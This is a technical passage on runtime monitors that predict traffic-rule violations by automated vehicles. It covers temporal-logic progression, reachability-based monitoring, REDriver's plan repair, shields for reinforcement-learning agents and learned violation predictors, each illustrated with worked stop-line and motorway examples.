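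A long formula can also be a bottleneck, because the size of its automaton grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length in the worst case. Winkler and colleagues tested an alternative called progression, which builds no automaton in advance. After each observation, it rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be checked, then tests whether anything could still satisfy the remainder. For example, "never cross a red light, and eventually reach the destination" stays the same until the car reaches the destination, after which only "never cross a red light" remains. If the car crosses a red light, the remainder is "false".

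The comparison of progression with the automaton method used rules extracted from records of business processes, with a limit of 180 seconds per case. Progression finished 3,535 of 3,637 cases and the automaton method finished 2,621. On cases that both finished, the automaton was typically faster. A combination that starts with progression and switches to the automaton once it is ready finished 3,577. These tests involved no vehicles, so they are evidence about the computation that long formulas require, not about driving.

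Formulas that contain arithmetic are even harder to monitor. Suppose a rule requires a car to keep moving forwards and to be at the 2-metre mark at some point. If the car goes from 0 to 3 metres in one step, it can no longer comply. A monitor that treats "at 2 metres" only as a true-or-false statement misses this, because it does not compare the car's position with the 2-metre mark. No algorithm can give the correct verdict for all such formulas, though methods exist for restricted classes. On 36 arithmetic problems, progression solved 32 and the automaton method solved 19.

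### Regions instead of states

Speed and distance vary continuously, so for signal temporal logic, working with regions is more natural than working with a list of states. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* and showed that a monitor that uses the system's equations of motion can reach a verdict earlier than one that does not.

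In *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, Han, Li and Yin (2025) extended earlier work to formulas with one time operator inside another. They describe the system by $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the control input, such as braking. An unfinished trace counts as violating the formula if every possible sequence of remaining inputs leads to a violation, and as feasible if at least one does not.

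Most of the work takes place before the drive. For a rule such as "always stay in the set $H$" up to step $T$, a program can calculate backwards:

$$F_T=H,\qquad F_k=\{x\in H:\ f(x,u)\in F_{k+1}\text{ for some input }u\}.$$

$F_k$ contains the states from which the vehicle can still comply. During the drive, the monitor only checks whether the current state is in $F_k$. With nested operators, the monitor must also store which inner conditions have been met and when. For example, "at every step for the next 10 steps, the condition must become true within 3 steps" covers 13 steps.

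Han and colleagues prove that their monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violations, assuming that the current state and input exactly determine the next state. Their model includes no other road users, whose behaviour a car's monitor would have to allow for.

### Four definitions of an approaching violation

In the stop-line example, assume that the light stays red, that full braking is 6 m/s² and that the brakes act 0.5 seconds after the command. The car then needs

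$$15\cdot 0.5+\frac{15^2}{2\cdot 6}=7.5+18.75=26.25\text{ m}$$

to stop. At constant speed it reaches that distance after 2.25 seconds and the line after 4 seconds. There are at least four things that "the car is going to break the rule" could mean here, and they lead to alarms at different times.

A violation could mean that the planned trajectory breaks the rule. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines two quantities for a plan. Time-to-violation is the first step at which the plan violates the formula. Time-to-comply is the latest step, up to that point, at which the vehicle could still leave the plan and comply. If the car plans to hold its speed for five seconds, time-to-violation is 4 seconds and time-to-comply is 2.25 seconds. If the plan complies, both are infinite.

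A plan can comply just because it is short. Under a common convention, which Lin and colleagues adopt for "always", anything after the plan ends counts as compliant. After 2.3 seconds the car is 25.5 metres from the line and can no longer stop in time. A 1.5-second plan from there at constant speed covers only 22.5 metres, so it ends 3 metres before the line and passes the check.

Under a much stricter definition, the monitor raises the alarm if any possible continuation breaks the rule. Without a limit on the horizon, it does so from the beginning, since nothing forces the car to brake. With a horizon of 2 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the car could cover 34 metres, so the alarm comes after 1.73 seconds. But a car waiting properly at the light, 3 metres behind the line, would also set off the alarm, because it could cover 4 metres within the horizon. This definition is more useful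 when there is no alarm, since the car then cannot break the rule within the horizon whatever the policy does.

The third definition requires that every continuation still open to the ego vehicle breaks the rule. Han and colleagues use "violated" to mean this kind of unavoidable violation. Their example is a vehicle approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. In the stop-line example, the violation becomes unavoidable at 2.25 seconds. This time depends on the assumed braking, not on the action the policy would choose. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres to stop, and crossing the line is unavoidable after one second.

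The light matters too. At 2.25 seconds the car is bound to cross the line, but it breaks the rule only if the light is still red when it gets there. With other road users the same question arises for everything they might do. If $u$ stands for the ego vehicle's actions and $w$ for the behaviour of everyone and everything else, the claim could be either of these:

$$\forall u\ \forall w:\ \text{violation}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\forall u\ \exists w:\ \text{violation}.$$

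On the left, the vehicle breaks the rule even if everyone else behaves as helpfully as possible. On the right, the vehicle has no action left that is certain to comply, but it may be lucky. If the light could turn green at any moment, the left-hand claim is false until the car actually crosses on red, while the right-hand one is true from 2.25 seconds. A safety component needs the right-hand version, whereas an investigator asking whether the car was doomed needs the left-hand one. (Strictly, the ego vehicle can react to what the others do, so $u$ should be a strategy and not a fixed list of actions.)

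An alarm that waits until a violation is unavoidable comes too late to prevent it. To intervene in time, the monitor has to check whether the next action would make the violation unavoidable. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it must order full braking at 2.2 seconds, when the car is 27 metres from the line, because by the next check the car would be 25.5 metres away and unable to stop before the line. Braking at 2.2 seconds stops the car 0.75 metres short of it.

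The fourth definition raises the alarm when the probability that this policy will commit a violation within the horizon exceeds a threshold. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates the probability with a Markov chain, a table of how often the system moved from each simplified state to each other state in recorded runs. Suppose engineers have recorded 1,000 approaches to a red light at 15 m/s, and the policy ran the light in 20 of them. At 60 metres, the estimated probability is 2%. In 50 of the approaches, including all 20 violations, the policy had not yet braked at 40 metres, so the estimate for a car in that situation is 40%. If 25 of the approaches, again including all 20 violations, had still not braked at 30 metres, the estimate there is 80%. For a car that has not braked, a monitor that checks at these distances would raise the alarm 1.33 seconds after the 60-metre point with a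 threshold of 30%, and 2 seconds after it with a threshold of 50%.

| What sets off the alarm | Time of the alarm in the example | Does it depend on the policy? | What it assumes about the light and other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planned trajectory breaks the rule | 2.0 s, for a 2-second plan at constant speed | Yes, through the plan | They behave as predicted |
| Some possible continuation breaks the rule | 1.73 s, for a 2-second horizon | No | They may do anything the model allows |
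| Every continuation open to the ego vehicle breaks the rule | 2.25 s | No | The light stays red; other rules need limits on what other drivers can do |
| The probability of a violation exceeds a threshold | 1.33 s or 2.0 s, depending on the threshold | Yes | They behave as in the recorded runs |

When engineers retrain the policy, the 1,000 recorded approaches no longer describe it, so they have to collect new ones. The 26.25-metre distance stays the same because it depends only on the speed, the brakes and the delay. Wang and Wei tested their monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic. The definition would also apply to a reinforcement-learning policy, but the probabilities would have to come from that policy's own runs.

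### How far ahead to look

If a policy outputs only single commands, the simplest substitute for a plan is to assume that the car will keep its current speed for the next few seconds. The monitor then raises an alarm if the car would reach the line within that time.

In the example, a look-ahead of 1.5 seconds gives an alarm after 2.5 seconds, 22.5 metres from the line. Even if the car brakes fully at once, it crosses the line at 6.7 m/s and stops 3.75 metres beyond it. A look-ahead of 2 seconds gives an alarm after 2.0 seconds, early enough for the car to stop 3.75 metres before the line.

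The shortest sufficient look-ahead is the stopping distance divided by the speed:

$$t_{\min}=t_d+\frac{v}{2b},$$

where $t_d$ is the delay, $v$ the speed and $b$ the braking. It is 1.75 seconds here, but 2.17 seconds at 20 m/s, and 3 seconds at 15 m/s on the wet road. A fixed look-ahead of 2 seconds is therefore enough in the example and too short in both of the other cases. A warning time means little until someone compares it with the time the vehicle needs to respond.

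### Turning a deadline into a countdown

Stopping at a red light means staying out of a forbidden region. Other rules require the vehicle to do something in time, such as moving off after the light turns green. Wang and Wei write such rules as

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\varphi_s\Rightarrow\mathsf{F}_{[0,K]}\,\varphi_t\big),$$

which means that whenever the trigger $\varphi_s$ is true, the response $\varphi_t$ must become true within $K$ steps. In their example, the trigger is a green light with no vehicle or pedestrian ahead that has priority, and the response is a speed above 0.5 m/s. $K$ is 100 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 10 seconds.

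The monitor handles this with a countdown. It starts in an idle state and sets a counter to $K$ if the trigger is true and the response is not. At each later step, it returns to idle if the car has moved off, and otherwise reduces the counter by one. If the car has still not moved once the counter has run out, the monitor enters an absorbing violation state, which it never leaves.

The rule about time has become "never enter the violation state", which the methods above can check. This makes the model larger, because each state of the car must be combined with each state of the countdown. With $K=100$ the countdown has 103 states, so even the four-state model of the stop line would grow to as many as 412. ProbGuard combines the countdown with its Markov chain in this way to estimate the probability of a violation.

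The countdown as printed allows one step too many. It reaches zero at $K$ steps after the trigger, but it still allows a response at the next step, which the formula does not. This hardly matters with a limit of 100 steps, but another of Wang and Wei's rules gives the car only two steps to stop in an emergency, and the countdown allows three. Starting it at $K-1$ would correct this.

A more serious problem with the formula is that the obligation remains even if the reason for it disappears. Suppose the light is green and the road is clear for a moment, and then a pedestrian steps in front of the car and stays there. The car rightly waits, but the monitor reports a violation after 10 seconds. The same happens if the light turns red again. One solution is to also return the countdown to idle when the trigger stops being true. The car then breaks the rule only if it stands still for 10 seconds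 straight while it could have driven.

A deadline can also become impossible to meet before it expires. If a stopped car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs 0.75 seconds to reach 0.5 m/s. If it receives the command to move less than 0.75 seconds before the deadline, it will miss the deadline, even though the counter still shows several steps. To detect this, the monitor needs a model of the car as well as the countdown.

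### When neither stopping nor driving on complies

All the examples so far had at least one compliant action at the start. A traffic light that turns amber can leave the car without any. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) presents a monitor for this situation, which traffic engineers call the dilemma zone. The monitor uses two distances from the stop line. $X_C$ is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and $X_0$ is the greatest distance from which it can still clear the intersection before the amber phase ends. If $X_0$ is smaller than $X_C$, a car between the two distances can neither stop safely nor clear the intersection in time.

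Suppose the amber phase lasts 3 seconds and the car has to travel 25 metres beyond the line to clear the intersection. At 15 m/s, $X_0$ is $45-25=20$ metres, while $X_C$ with full braking is again 26.25 metres. If the light changes when the car is 23 metres away, full braking stops it 3.25 metres past the line. If it drives on at the same speed, it is 3 metres short of clearing the intersection when the light turns red.

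If the rule formula requires one or the other, the violation is unavoidable from the moment the light changes. A monitor that assumed the light would stay green could not have predicted it. Approaching at a different constant speed does not help, because every such speed has a dilemma zone with these values. Lengthening the amber phase to 4 seconds makes $X_0$ 35 metres at 15 m/s, and the zone disappears.

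The law is more lenient than this formula. The Vienna Convention lets a vehicle pass an amber light if it cannot stop safely when the light appears. The car in the example reaches the line after about 1.5 seconds, while the light is still amber, so it may lawfully drive on. The dilemma comes from the added requirement to clear the intersection before red. That requirement makes sense for safety, but a monitor that reports every such case as a traffic offence would be wrong.

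Aniculaesei and Elhajji's monitor triggers emergency braking in the dilemma zone. Whether this works depends on the braking rate used to calculate $X_C$. If $X_C$ is based on full braking, the car cannot stop before the line, and emergency braking causes the violation it is meant to prevent. If $X_C$ is based on gentle braking at 3 m/s², it is 45 metres, and emergency braking succeeds from anywhere beyond 26.25 metres but still fails between 20 and 26.25 metres.

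Another of their formulas requires the car to drive on whenever it is within $X_0$ as the light changes. With the 4-second amber phase, this includes a car 30 metres away, which can stop and therefore must stop under the Convention. The formula should apply only if the car is also closer than $X_C$. Their rule for ordinary braking applies only when the distance exactly equals $X_C$, and a car that moves 1.5 metres between checks will usually skip that exact distance. Their program avoids this by using an inequality with a tolerance.

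The monitor was tested in the AirSim simulator with a manually controlled vehicle in place of an automated driving system. In 100 runs at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the vehicle committed no violation, and the monitor typically reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds. The vehicle approached a red light in these scenarios, so they are weak evidence for the amber rules. The monitor could also be used with a learned policy, since it needs only the vehicle's speed, its distance from the light and the light's colour, but the tests do not show how often such a policy would enter the dilemma zone. The monitor can also read the colour from the wrong light. At 20 to 25 metres, about where the dilemma zone in the example begins, it misidentified one or two lights for other lanes or directions as the vehicle's own.

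## Checking the trajectory the vehicle intends to follow

If a driving system produces a planned trajectory, a monitor can predict violations without a model of the policy. It combines the plan with predicted trajectories for the other road users to form a trace of the next few seconds, in the same format as a recorded trace, and evaluates the rule formula on it. The monitor doesn't need recorded violations to learn from, and an alarm identifies the rule the vehicle is predicted to break. Its accuracy depends on how closely the vehicle follows the plan and how well the predictions match what other road users do.

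### REDriver

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built such a monitor, *REDriver*, for Apollo, the driving software on which Wang and Wei later tested ProbGuard. Apollo is a set of separate modules for perception, planning and control rather than a reinforcement-learning policy. REDriver intercepts the messages between these modules.

REDriver reads the planned trajectory and Apollo's predictions of where each vehicle and pedestrian will be and what colour the traffic light will show. The trajectory typically has hundreds of waypoints, each with a time, position, speed, acceleration, steering angle and gear. It lacks some variables, such as the state of the fog lights, because Apollo sets them only when it generates the commands for the vehicle. REDriver leaves these variables blank and accepts the plan if some values for them would satisfy the formula. It checks the commands separately before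 they take effect.

The formulas come from LawBreaker, an earlier tool that searches for scenarios in which Apollo breaks Chinese traffic law. For a vehicle that is not turning right, the rule about red lights is roughly

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\text{red}\wedge(d_{\text{line}}<2\vee d_{\text{junction}}<2)\Rightarrow\mathsf{F}_{[0,3]}\,(\text{speed}<0.5)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance in metres. (This is lenient. A car that crosses the line on red and stops in the middle of the junction within three seconds complies.)

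Sun and colleagues work through a plan in which the car slows down for a changing light, but not enough:

| Time | Planned speed | Distance to the stop line | Predicted light | Robustness of the plan up to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7.01 m/s | 44 m | green | 42 |
| 2 s | 6.13 m/s | 30.66 m | amber | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 5.44 m/s | 19.17 m | amber | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 5.09 m/s | 8.15 m | amber | 6.15 |
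| 8 s | 3.89 m/s | −0.75 m | red | 0 |

REDriver intervenes when the robustness of the whole plan is no higher than a threshold θ. The threshold is normally above zero, to leave room for wrong predictions. With θ = 10, this plan fails, and the first waypoint below the threshold is at 6 seconds.

The next step is to work out which variable to change at that waypoint. REDriver calculates the gradient, which says how much the robustness rises or falls when each variable changes slightly. The functions min and max are hard to differentiate, so it replaces them with smooth versions:

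$$\widetilde{\max}\{x_1,\dots,x_m\}=\frac{1}{a}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{a x_i},\qquad \widetilde{\min}\{x_1,\dots,x_m\}=-\widetilde{\max}\{-x_1,\dots,-x_m\},$$

with $a=10$. The distances to the stop line and to the junction are equal in this example, so each has a gradient of 0.5, and the other gradients are practically zero. REDriver picks the variable with the largest gradient among those that the vehicle controls, and changes it by

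$$\delta=\frac{\theta-\rho}{\text{gradient}}=\frac{10-6.15}{0.5}=7.7\text{ m}.$$

If a change lowers the robustness, REDriver halves the change until the robustness rises. Here the waypoint moves back from 35.85 to 28.15 metres along the road, and the robustness rises to 13.85. This increase is larger than intended because moving the car back increases both distances at once. A shift of 3.85 metres would have been enough.

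The rest of the plan stays the same, so no car could follow the result. The car would have to cover 3.3 metres between the fourth and sixth seconds and 16.6 metres in the next two, and it would still end up past the line on red. Sun and colleagues accept that the repair ignores how the variables depend on each other, because physically modelling those relations would amount to rebuilding Apollo's planner. The repair is better understood as a temporary correction that makes the controller brake to reach the earlier waypoint. Apollo soon produces a new plan, and REDriver checks that one too.

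### What the tests found

Sun and colleagues replayed LawBreaker's scenarios in a simulator, 100 times each, with Apollo 6.0 and 7.0. They counted a rule as enforced if more than half of the runs with REDriver obeyed it. Seven of the 14 rules and sub-rules met this standard, including ones on traffic lights, lane changes and a speed limit. At the best threshold for each, the share of compliant runs rose by 30 to 56 percentage points. They attribute the seven failures to the simulator, which, for example, ignored the command to switch on the fog lights.

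They then examined the traffic-light law at three junctions. The table gives the number of compliant runs out of 100 with Apollo 7.0.

| Junction | Apollo alone | θ = 0 | Best θ | θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 (θ = 0.7 or 0.9) | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 (θ = 0.9) | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 (θ = 0.6) | 43 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo mostly broke the law by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver made it drive on. The large improvements there are therefore weak evidence that REDriver prevents dangerous violations such as running a red light. At the T-junction, traffic was heavy and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command, which takes priority over the planned trajectory, so the car did not follow the plan even if REDriver had repaired it.

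The sudden drop at θ = 1.0 probably comes from how the formula represents traffic-light colours as numbers. REDriver codes amber as 0, green as 1 and red as 2, and the robustness of "the light is red" is minus the difference between the current colour and 2. A car that drives correctly through a green light therefore gets a robustness of exactly 1 for the red-light rule. Sun and colleagues report that many valid trajectories have this value, and with a threshold of 1, REDriver tries to repair all of them. The same coding means that the robustness of the red-light rule never falls below 0, so a car that creeps over the line on red and one that races across both get 0.

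REDriver took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average to check a plan, and never more than 12, which added about 4 to 6% to Apollo's planning time. It changed between 2.5 and 9% of the plans when θ was below 1.0, and up to 52% at the T-junction when θ was 1.0 or higher. The average change was less than a metre.

The method would also work with a reinforcement-learning policy that outputs a trajectory, as in PlanRL, because it treats the planner as a black box. The pass rates would not apply to such a policy, since they depend on how Apollo drives. The monitor would also need predictions of other road users, which Apollo provides but many learned policies do not.

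### One likely future or all possible ones

REDriver checks the plan against a single predicted future. *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, instead checks each planned trajectory against every future within assumed limits, such as a maximum acceleration for the other vehicles. It does this while the vehicle drives, and it allows for uncertain measurements as well as uncertain behaviour.

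Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to cross a main road and would clear the junction in 4.5 seconds on its planned trajectory. A car on the main road is 80 metres away and approaching at 15 m/s. The ego vehicle must clear the junction before that car arrives.

| Assumption about the other car | Earliest arrival | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its speed | 5.3 s | complies |
| It may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² | 4.2 s | may violate |
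| It may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², but not beyond 60 km/h | 4.8 s | complies |

A monitor that assumes constant speed misses the violation if the driver accelerates hard. A monitor that allows for any acceleration up to 2 m/s² catches it, but also raises many false alarms when the driver doesn't accelerate hard. Assuming a top speed removes those false alarms but misses drivers who exceed it. A set-based prediction is therefore guaranteed to hold only for road users who stay within its assumed limits.

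False alarms also become more common as the horizon grows, until hardly any plan in dense traffic would pass the check. If a car ahead is driving at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², its possible positions span 5 metres after one second, 20 metres after two and 44 metres after three. If the ego vehicle is following 30 metres behind at the same speed, a plan to hold that speed for three seconds fails, because the ego vehicle would cover 60 metres and the car ahead might stop after 25.

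A less demanding check tests only whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision by braking after the first part of the plan. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, it stops within 35 metres, well short of the stopped car 55 metres ahead. The check relies on a fallback manoeuvre being ready.

Checking a rule formula can cause false alarms that collision checks do not, if the monitor calculates the worst value of each predicate separately. It may combine the smallest gap, which occurs if another car brakes, with a lane change that the same car could make only by accelerating. The monitor then reports a violation even though no single future contains both. To avoid these false alarms, it has to evaluate the whole formula on each possible future, which takes more computation.

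Shields for reinforcement learning use both kinds of prediction. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) cites one shield that blocks risky actions using a prediction module, and another that selects safe actions using all the positions other vehicles could occupy. REDriver compromises between the two by predicting a single future and using its threshold to require a margin. The right size of that margin depends on how wrong the predictions are, not on the scale of the formula.

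### When the policy outputs only its next action

If a policy outputs single commands, a monitor that can run a copy of it can predict the vehicle's trajectory by simulation. Xie and Liu's policy, for example, outputs an acceleration every quarter of a second, so a three-second prediction takes 12 rounds. In each round, the monitor gives the copy the simulated positions and speeds, gets back an acceleration, and moves every vehicle forward by a quarter of a second. The monitor can then apply the formula to the resulting trajectory.

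Running the policy forward in simulation works well when its input is a list of 20 numbers. A policy that drives from camera images would need a realistic simulated image in every round. Errors can also build up, because a slightly wrong predicted position may lead the policy to a different action, which makes the next prediction less accurate. The simulated drivers need to react to the ego vehicle, or the monitor will predict collisions with drivers who would have braked. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, a single run covers only one of its possible trajectories.

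A monitor can also check the next action against a small model of the road, without predicting what the policy will do afterwards. In 2025, ABZ, a conference on formal methods, provided a test case for this in which agents trained by reinforcement learning drive on a simulated motorway with one lane or three. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test a shield. In each cycle, the agent ranks its possible actions, such as speeding up, slowing down or changing lane. The shield copies the current positions and speeds into a formal model, and a model checker searches for a way in which the top-ranked action could, before the next cycle, bring the time to collision with any other vehicle below 2 seconds. If it finds one, the shield tries the next action on the list, and the vehicle executes the first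 action for which the search finds no such case.

Tran and colleagues' search is short because, unlike ordinary model checking, it starts from one known state and covers one cycle. They report that the shield prevented collisions and improved compliance with the two-second rule, but slightly reduced efficiency. The agents it protected were learned driving policies, so the result is directly relevant to such policies, though the agents drove in a much simpler world than a real road.

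The short search can approve an action that makes a later violation unavoidable, because it relies on their argument that an action only has to be safe until the next check. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a car moving at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the vehicle keeps its speed for one second, the gap shrinks to 40 metres and the time to collision to exactly 2 seconds. The rule still allows this, so the shield would approve the action. But if the vehicle can brake at no more than 5 m/s², the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds a second later, even if it brakes as hard as it can. Braking one second earlier would have kept the time to collision above 2.8 seconds throughout.

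Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, solve this problem for the single-lane version of the test case. They first prove that a set of permitted actions keeps the car safe for an unlimited time, then derive a condition that a monitor can check at each step. Their introductory example is a car at position $p>0$ that can choose its velocity $v$ directly, must never reach zero, and gets a new command at least every $T$ seconds. The condition is

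$$p+T\,v>0.$$

Looking one cycle ahead is enough here because the car can always stand still in the next cycle. A real car cannot stop instantly, so the condition for the motorway has to guarantee that the car still has room to brake.

Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator supplied with the test case did not match its written specification. After trying to correct the inconsistencies, they still found many situations in which the two neural networks they examined acted unsafely. An agent trained in that simulator learns to drive under conditions the proof does not describe.

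### What a simple distance check achieved

*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, uses the same test case but no search. The enforcer calculates the RSS safe distance from the current speeds and replaces the agent's action with "slower" if the gap is shorter than that distance. This is in effect a set-based prediction reduced to one formula, because the RSS distance already accounts for the hardest braking assumed of the car ahead. Some versions of the enforcer also speed the vehicle up when the road is clear or move it to a free lane on the right.

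The tests used two kinds of agent, one trained to drive fast without crashing and one rewarded for crashing. Both learned by deep Q-learning, in which a critic scores each possible action and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

| Agent and road | Crashes without the enforcer | Crashes with the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal agent, one lane | 0 in 100 runs | 0 in 300 runs |
| Normal agent, three lanes | 10 in 100 runs | 0 in 100 runs |
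| Agent rewarded for crashing, one lane | 100 in 100 runs | 0 in 300 runs |
| Agent rewarded for crashing, three lanes | 100 in 100 runs | 1 in 100 runs |

In total, crashes fell from 210 in 400 runs to 1 in 800. But 200 of the 210 involved agents that were trying to crash, so the total mainly shows that the enforcer can control a hostile policy. The evidence for the normal agent is that its crashes on three lanes fell from 10 to none.

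Bombarda and colleagues traced the remaining crash to a limit on what the agent could observe. The simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and the car directly in front was not among them until the ego vehicle overtook another one. With one decision per second, the enforcer then reacted too late. There were no crashes with two decisions per second, including in 50 extra runs of the same set-up.

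On three lanes, the enforcer changed nearly half of the agent's actions. A monitor can prevent every violation of a distance rule by making the vehicle too slow to be useful. The enforcer's most cautious version always assumes that the ego vehicle is at top speed and the car ahead is standing still. With that version, the normal agent covered about 80 metres on the single lane in 100 seconds, compared with nearly a kilometre without it. The distance was so short partly because the agent tends to slow to a halt when it detects no car ahead.

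### Where plan checking breaks

A plan covers a few seconds, and some rules take longer to decide. For example, a six-second plan that leaves the car standing neither satisfies nor breaks the rule that gave a car 10 seconds to move off at a green light. The monitor has to join the plan to the recorded trace and continue the countdown from one plan to the next. It also needs the trace to check rules about the past, because a plan that begins after a cut-in does not show when the cut-in started. To guard against violations just beyond the end of the plan, such as failing to stop at a line that the plan does not quite reach, the monitor can require that the vehicle still be able to comply from the last planned state.

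A policy that replans at every step can keep postponing the braking that a rule requires. In the stop-line example, each plan could hold the car's speed for another moment and then brake fully. Every plan complies until the car is too close to stop and no compliant plan exists. The monitor then raises its alarm too late, unless the vehicle can still carry out the last plan that passed.

Wrong predictions do the most harm when the planner and the monitor share them. If Apollo predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, it plans to drive past, and REDriver checks the plan against the same prediction and approves it. REDriver also assumes that the sensor data are accurate. An independent predictor would not share all of Apollo's errors, though it might still make the same mistake if it was trained on similar data or used the same cameras.

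The vehicle may also depart from a plan that passed the check, as Apollo did when its stop command took over at the T-junction. A slippery road can have the same effect. The monitor can detect this by comparing the vehicle's actual and planned positions at each step, and it should discard its earlier approval once they differ by more than a set margin.

### When the stated manoeuvre and the plan disagree

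Some recent driving models describe in words what they are about to do, and *Drive the Thoughts* (August 2026) uses these descriptions as another check on the plan. It studies Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters. The model takes camera images and produces a short explanation, such as "change lane to the left because traffic ahead is slower", followed by a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. The monitor checks whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre.

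An explanation must be reliable before it can serve as a standard for checking the trajectory. Yu, Feng and Elbaum judged 150 explanations by hand and found 50 unreliable. In 43 of these, the model relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a trajectory that did not match the explanation.

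The monitor uses a language model as a judge, which can mistake a bend in the road for a lane change if it is given only the trajectory's raw coordinates. The best version therefore also gives the judge a description of the trajectory relative to the map lane that the trajectory follows most closely. This raised F1 scores across four judges from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, but false alarms remained common. F1 combines the share of inconsistencies found with the share of alarms that are correct.

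In these tests, 27% of the inconsistent trajectories were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. However, only nine trajectories were unsafe, seven inconsistent and two consistent. The comparison also includes only explanations that people had already judged reliable, and a car on the road has nobody to make that judgment.

NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to refine an earlier model in the same family, Alpamayo-R1, so these models are closer to a reinforcement-learning policy than Apollo is. Policies that output only an acceleration or a steering angle provide no explanation for the monitor to compare with the trajectory. A trajectory that matches its explanation can still be illegal. If both have the vehicle driving through a red light, the monitor finds no inconsistency, so the trajectory itself still has to be checked against the rule formula.

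## Learning to predict violations before they happen

Checking a plan against a traffic rule requires a planned trajectory and predictions for the other road users, and many learned policies output neither. A monitor can instead learn to predict violations directly. Engineers record many drives, label every violation using the rule formula, and train a classifier on the labeled recordings. During a drive, the classifier takes the last few seconds of the trace and outputs the probability that the vehicle will break the rule within the prediction horizon.

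Even when trajectory predictions are available, predicting the verdict directly can be more accurate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a car will brake at 5 m/s² for no reason, and otherwise it will keep its speed. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, which is braking at 1.5 m/s². The rule against unnecessary braking, G2*, permits up to 2 m/s², so evaluating its formula on the predicted trajectory gives no violation. The result is the same for a network that outputs the most likely trajectory, because it predicts that the car will keep its speed. A classifier trained on verdicts can instead output the 30% probability of a violation.

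Direct training also gives more weight to prediction errors that affect the rule's verdict. In the earlier example of a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, the required gap was 26.2 metres. If the car behind is driving 1 m/s faster than predicted, it needs 4.1 metres more. This error can change the verdict when the gap is near the limit, but not when the gap is 100 metres. A network trained on position errors gives it the same weight in both cases.

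However, the classifier needs recorded violations to learn from, and engineers have to retrain it for each rule. It also raises an alarm without predicting a trajectory, so nobody can see how the violation is expected to happen.

### Human drivers on German motorways

Gressenbuch and Althoff compared the two approaches on human drivers, using highD, a collection of 110,000 vehicle trajectories recorded on six sections of German motorway. They wanted to predict when a driver would break a rule, because self-driving vehicles usually plan on the assumption that other road users will follow the rules.

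Their networks read 1.6 seconds of history and output 20 probabilities, one for each 0.2-second step of the next 4 seconds. One design was an ordinary feed-forward network, and the other was a recurrent network, which processes the time steps in order. Both could receive four kinds of input: the vehicle's recent movements, its position and speed relative to one other vehicle, the robustness of each predicate in the rule, and the robustness of the whole rule. The other vehicle was the one that came closest to causing a violation, or was already causing the worst one. Using only one other vehicle keeps the input the same size however many are nearby.

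Violations of G2* occurred in only 0.02% of time steps, so a network could have scored almost perfectly in training by never predicting one. Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore discarded compliant examples at random until violations made up 40% of the training set. They also used a training loss that gives more weight to examples the network predicts poorly.

The baseline predicted a trajectory and then applied the formulas to it. It received 5 seconds of history and data on up to nine surrounding vehicles, which was more than the direct networks received. Its predicted positions were off by 0.01 metres on average at the first step and 0.76 metres at the last.

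To compare them, Gressenbuch and Althoff used the F2 score,

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ the share of violations found. It penalises missed violations more than false alarms. A predictor that finds 90% of violations with half its alarms correct scores 0.78, while one that finds half of them with 90% of its alarms correct scores 0.55.

| Rule | Time steps in violation | Direct prediction compared with the baseline |
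|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 11.47% | better |
| Speed limit | 36.65% | equal |
| Unnecessary braking (G2*) | 0.02% | better up to 2.4 seconds ahead, then worse |

The result for unnecessary braking is the least encouraging because the averaging argument seems strongest for that rule. The direct networks had very few violations to learn from and failed to recognise violations more than about two seconds ahead. Gressenbuch and Althoff add that unnecessary braking has, by definition, no visible cause, so there may be no pattern to learn.

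The best combination of inputs always included the robustness of the predicates, and networks that received only movements did worse on all three rules. This may be partly because the robustness of "keeps to the speed limit" reflects the local speed limit, which a list of positions and speeds does not contain.

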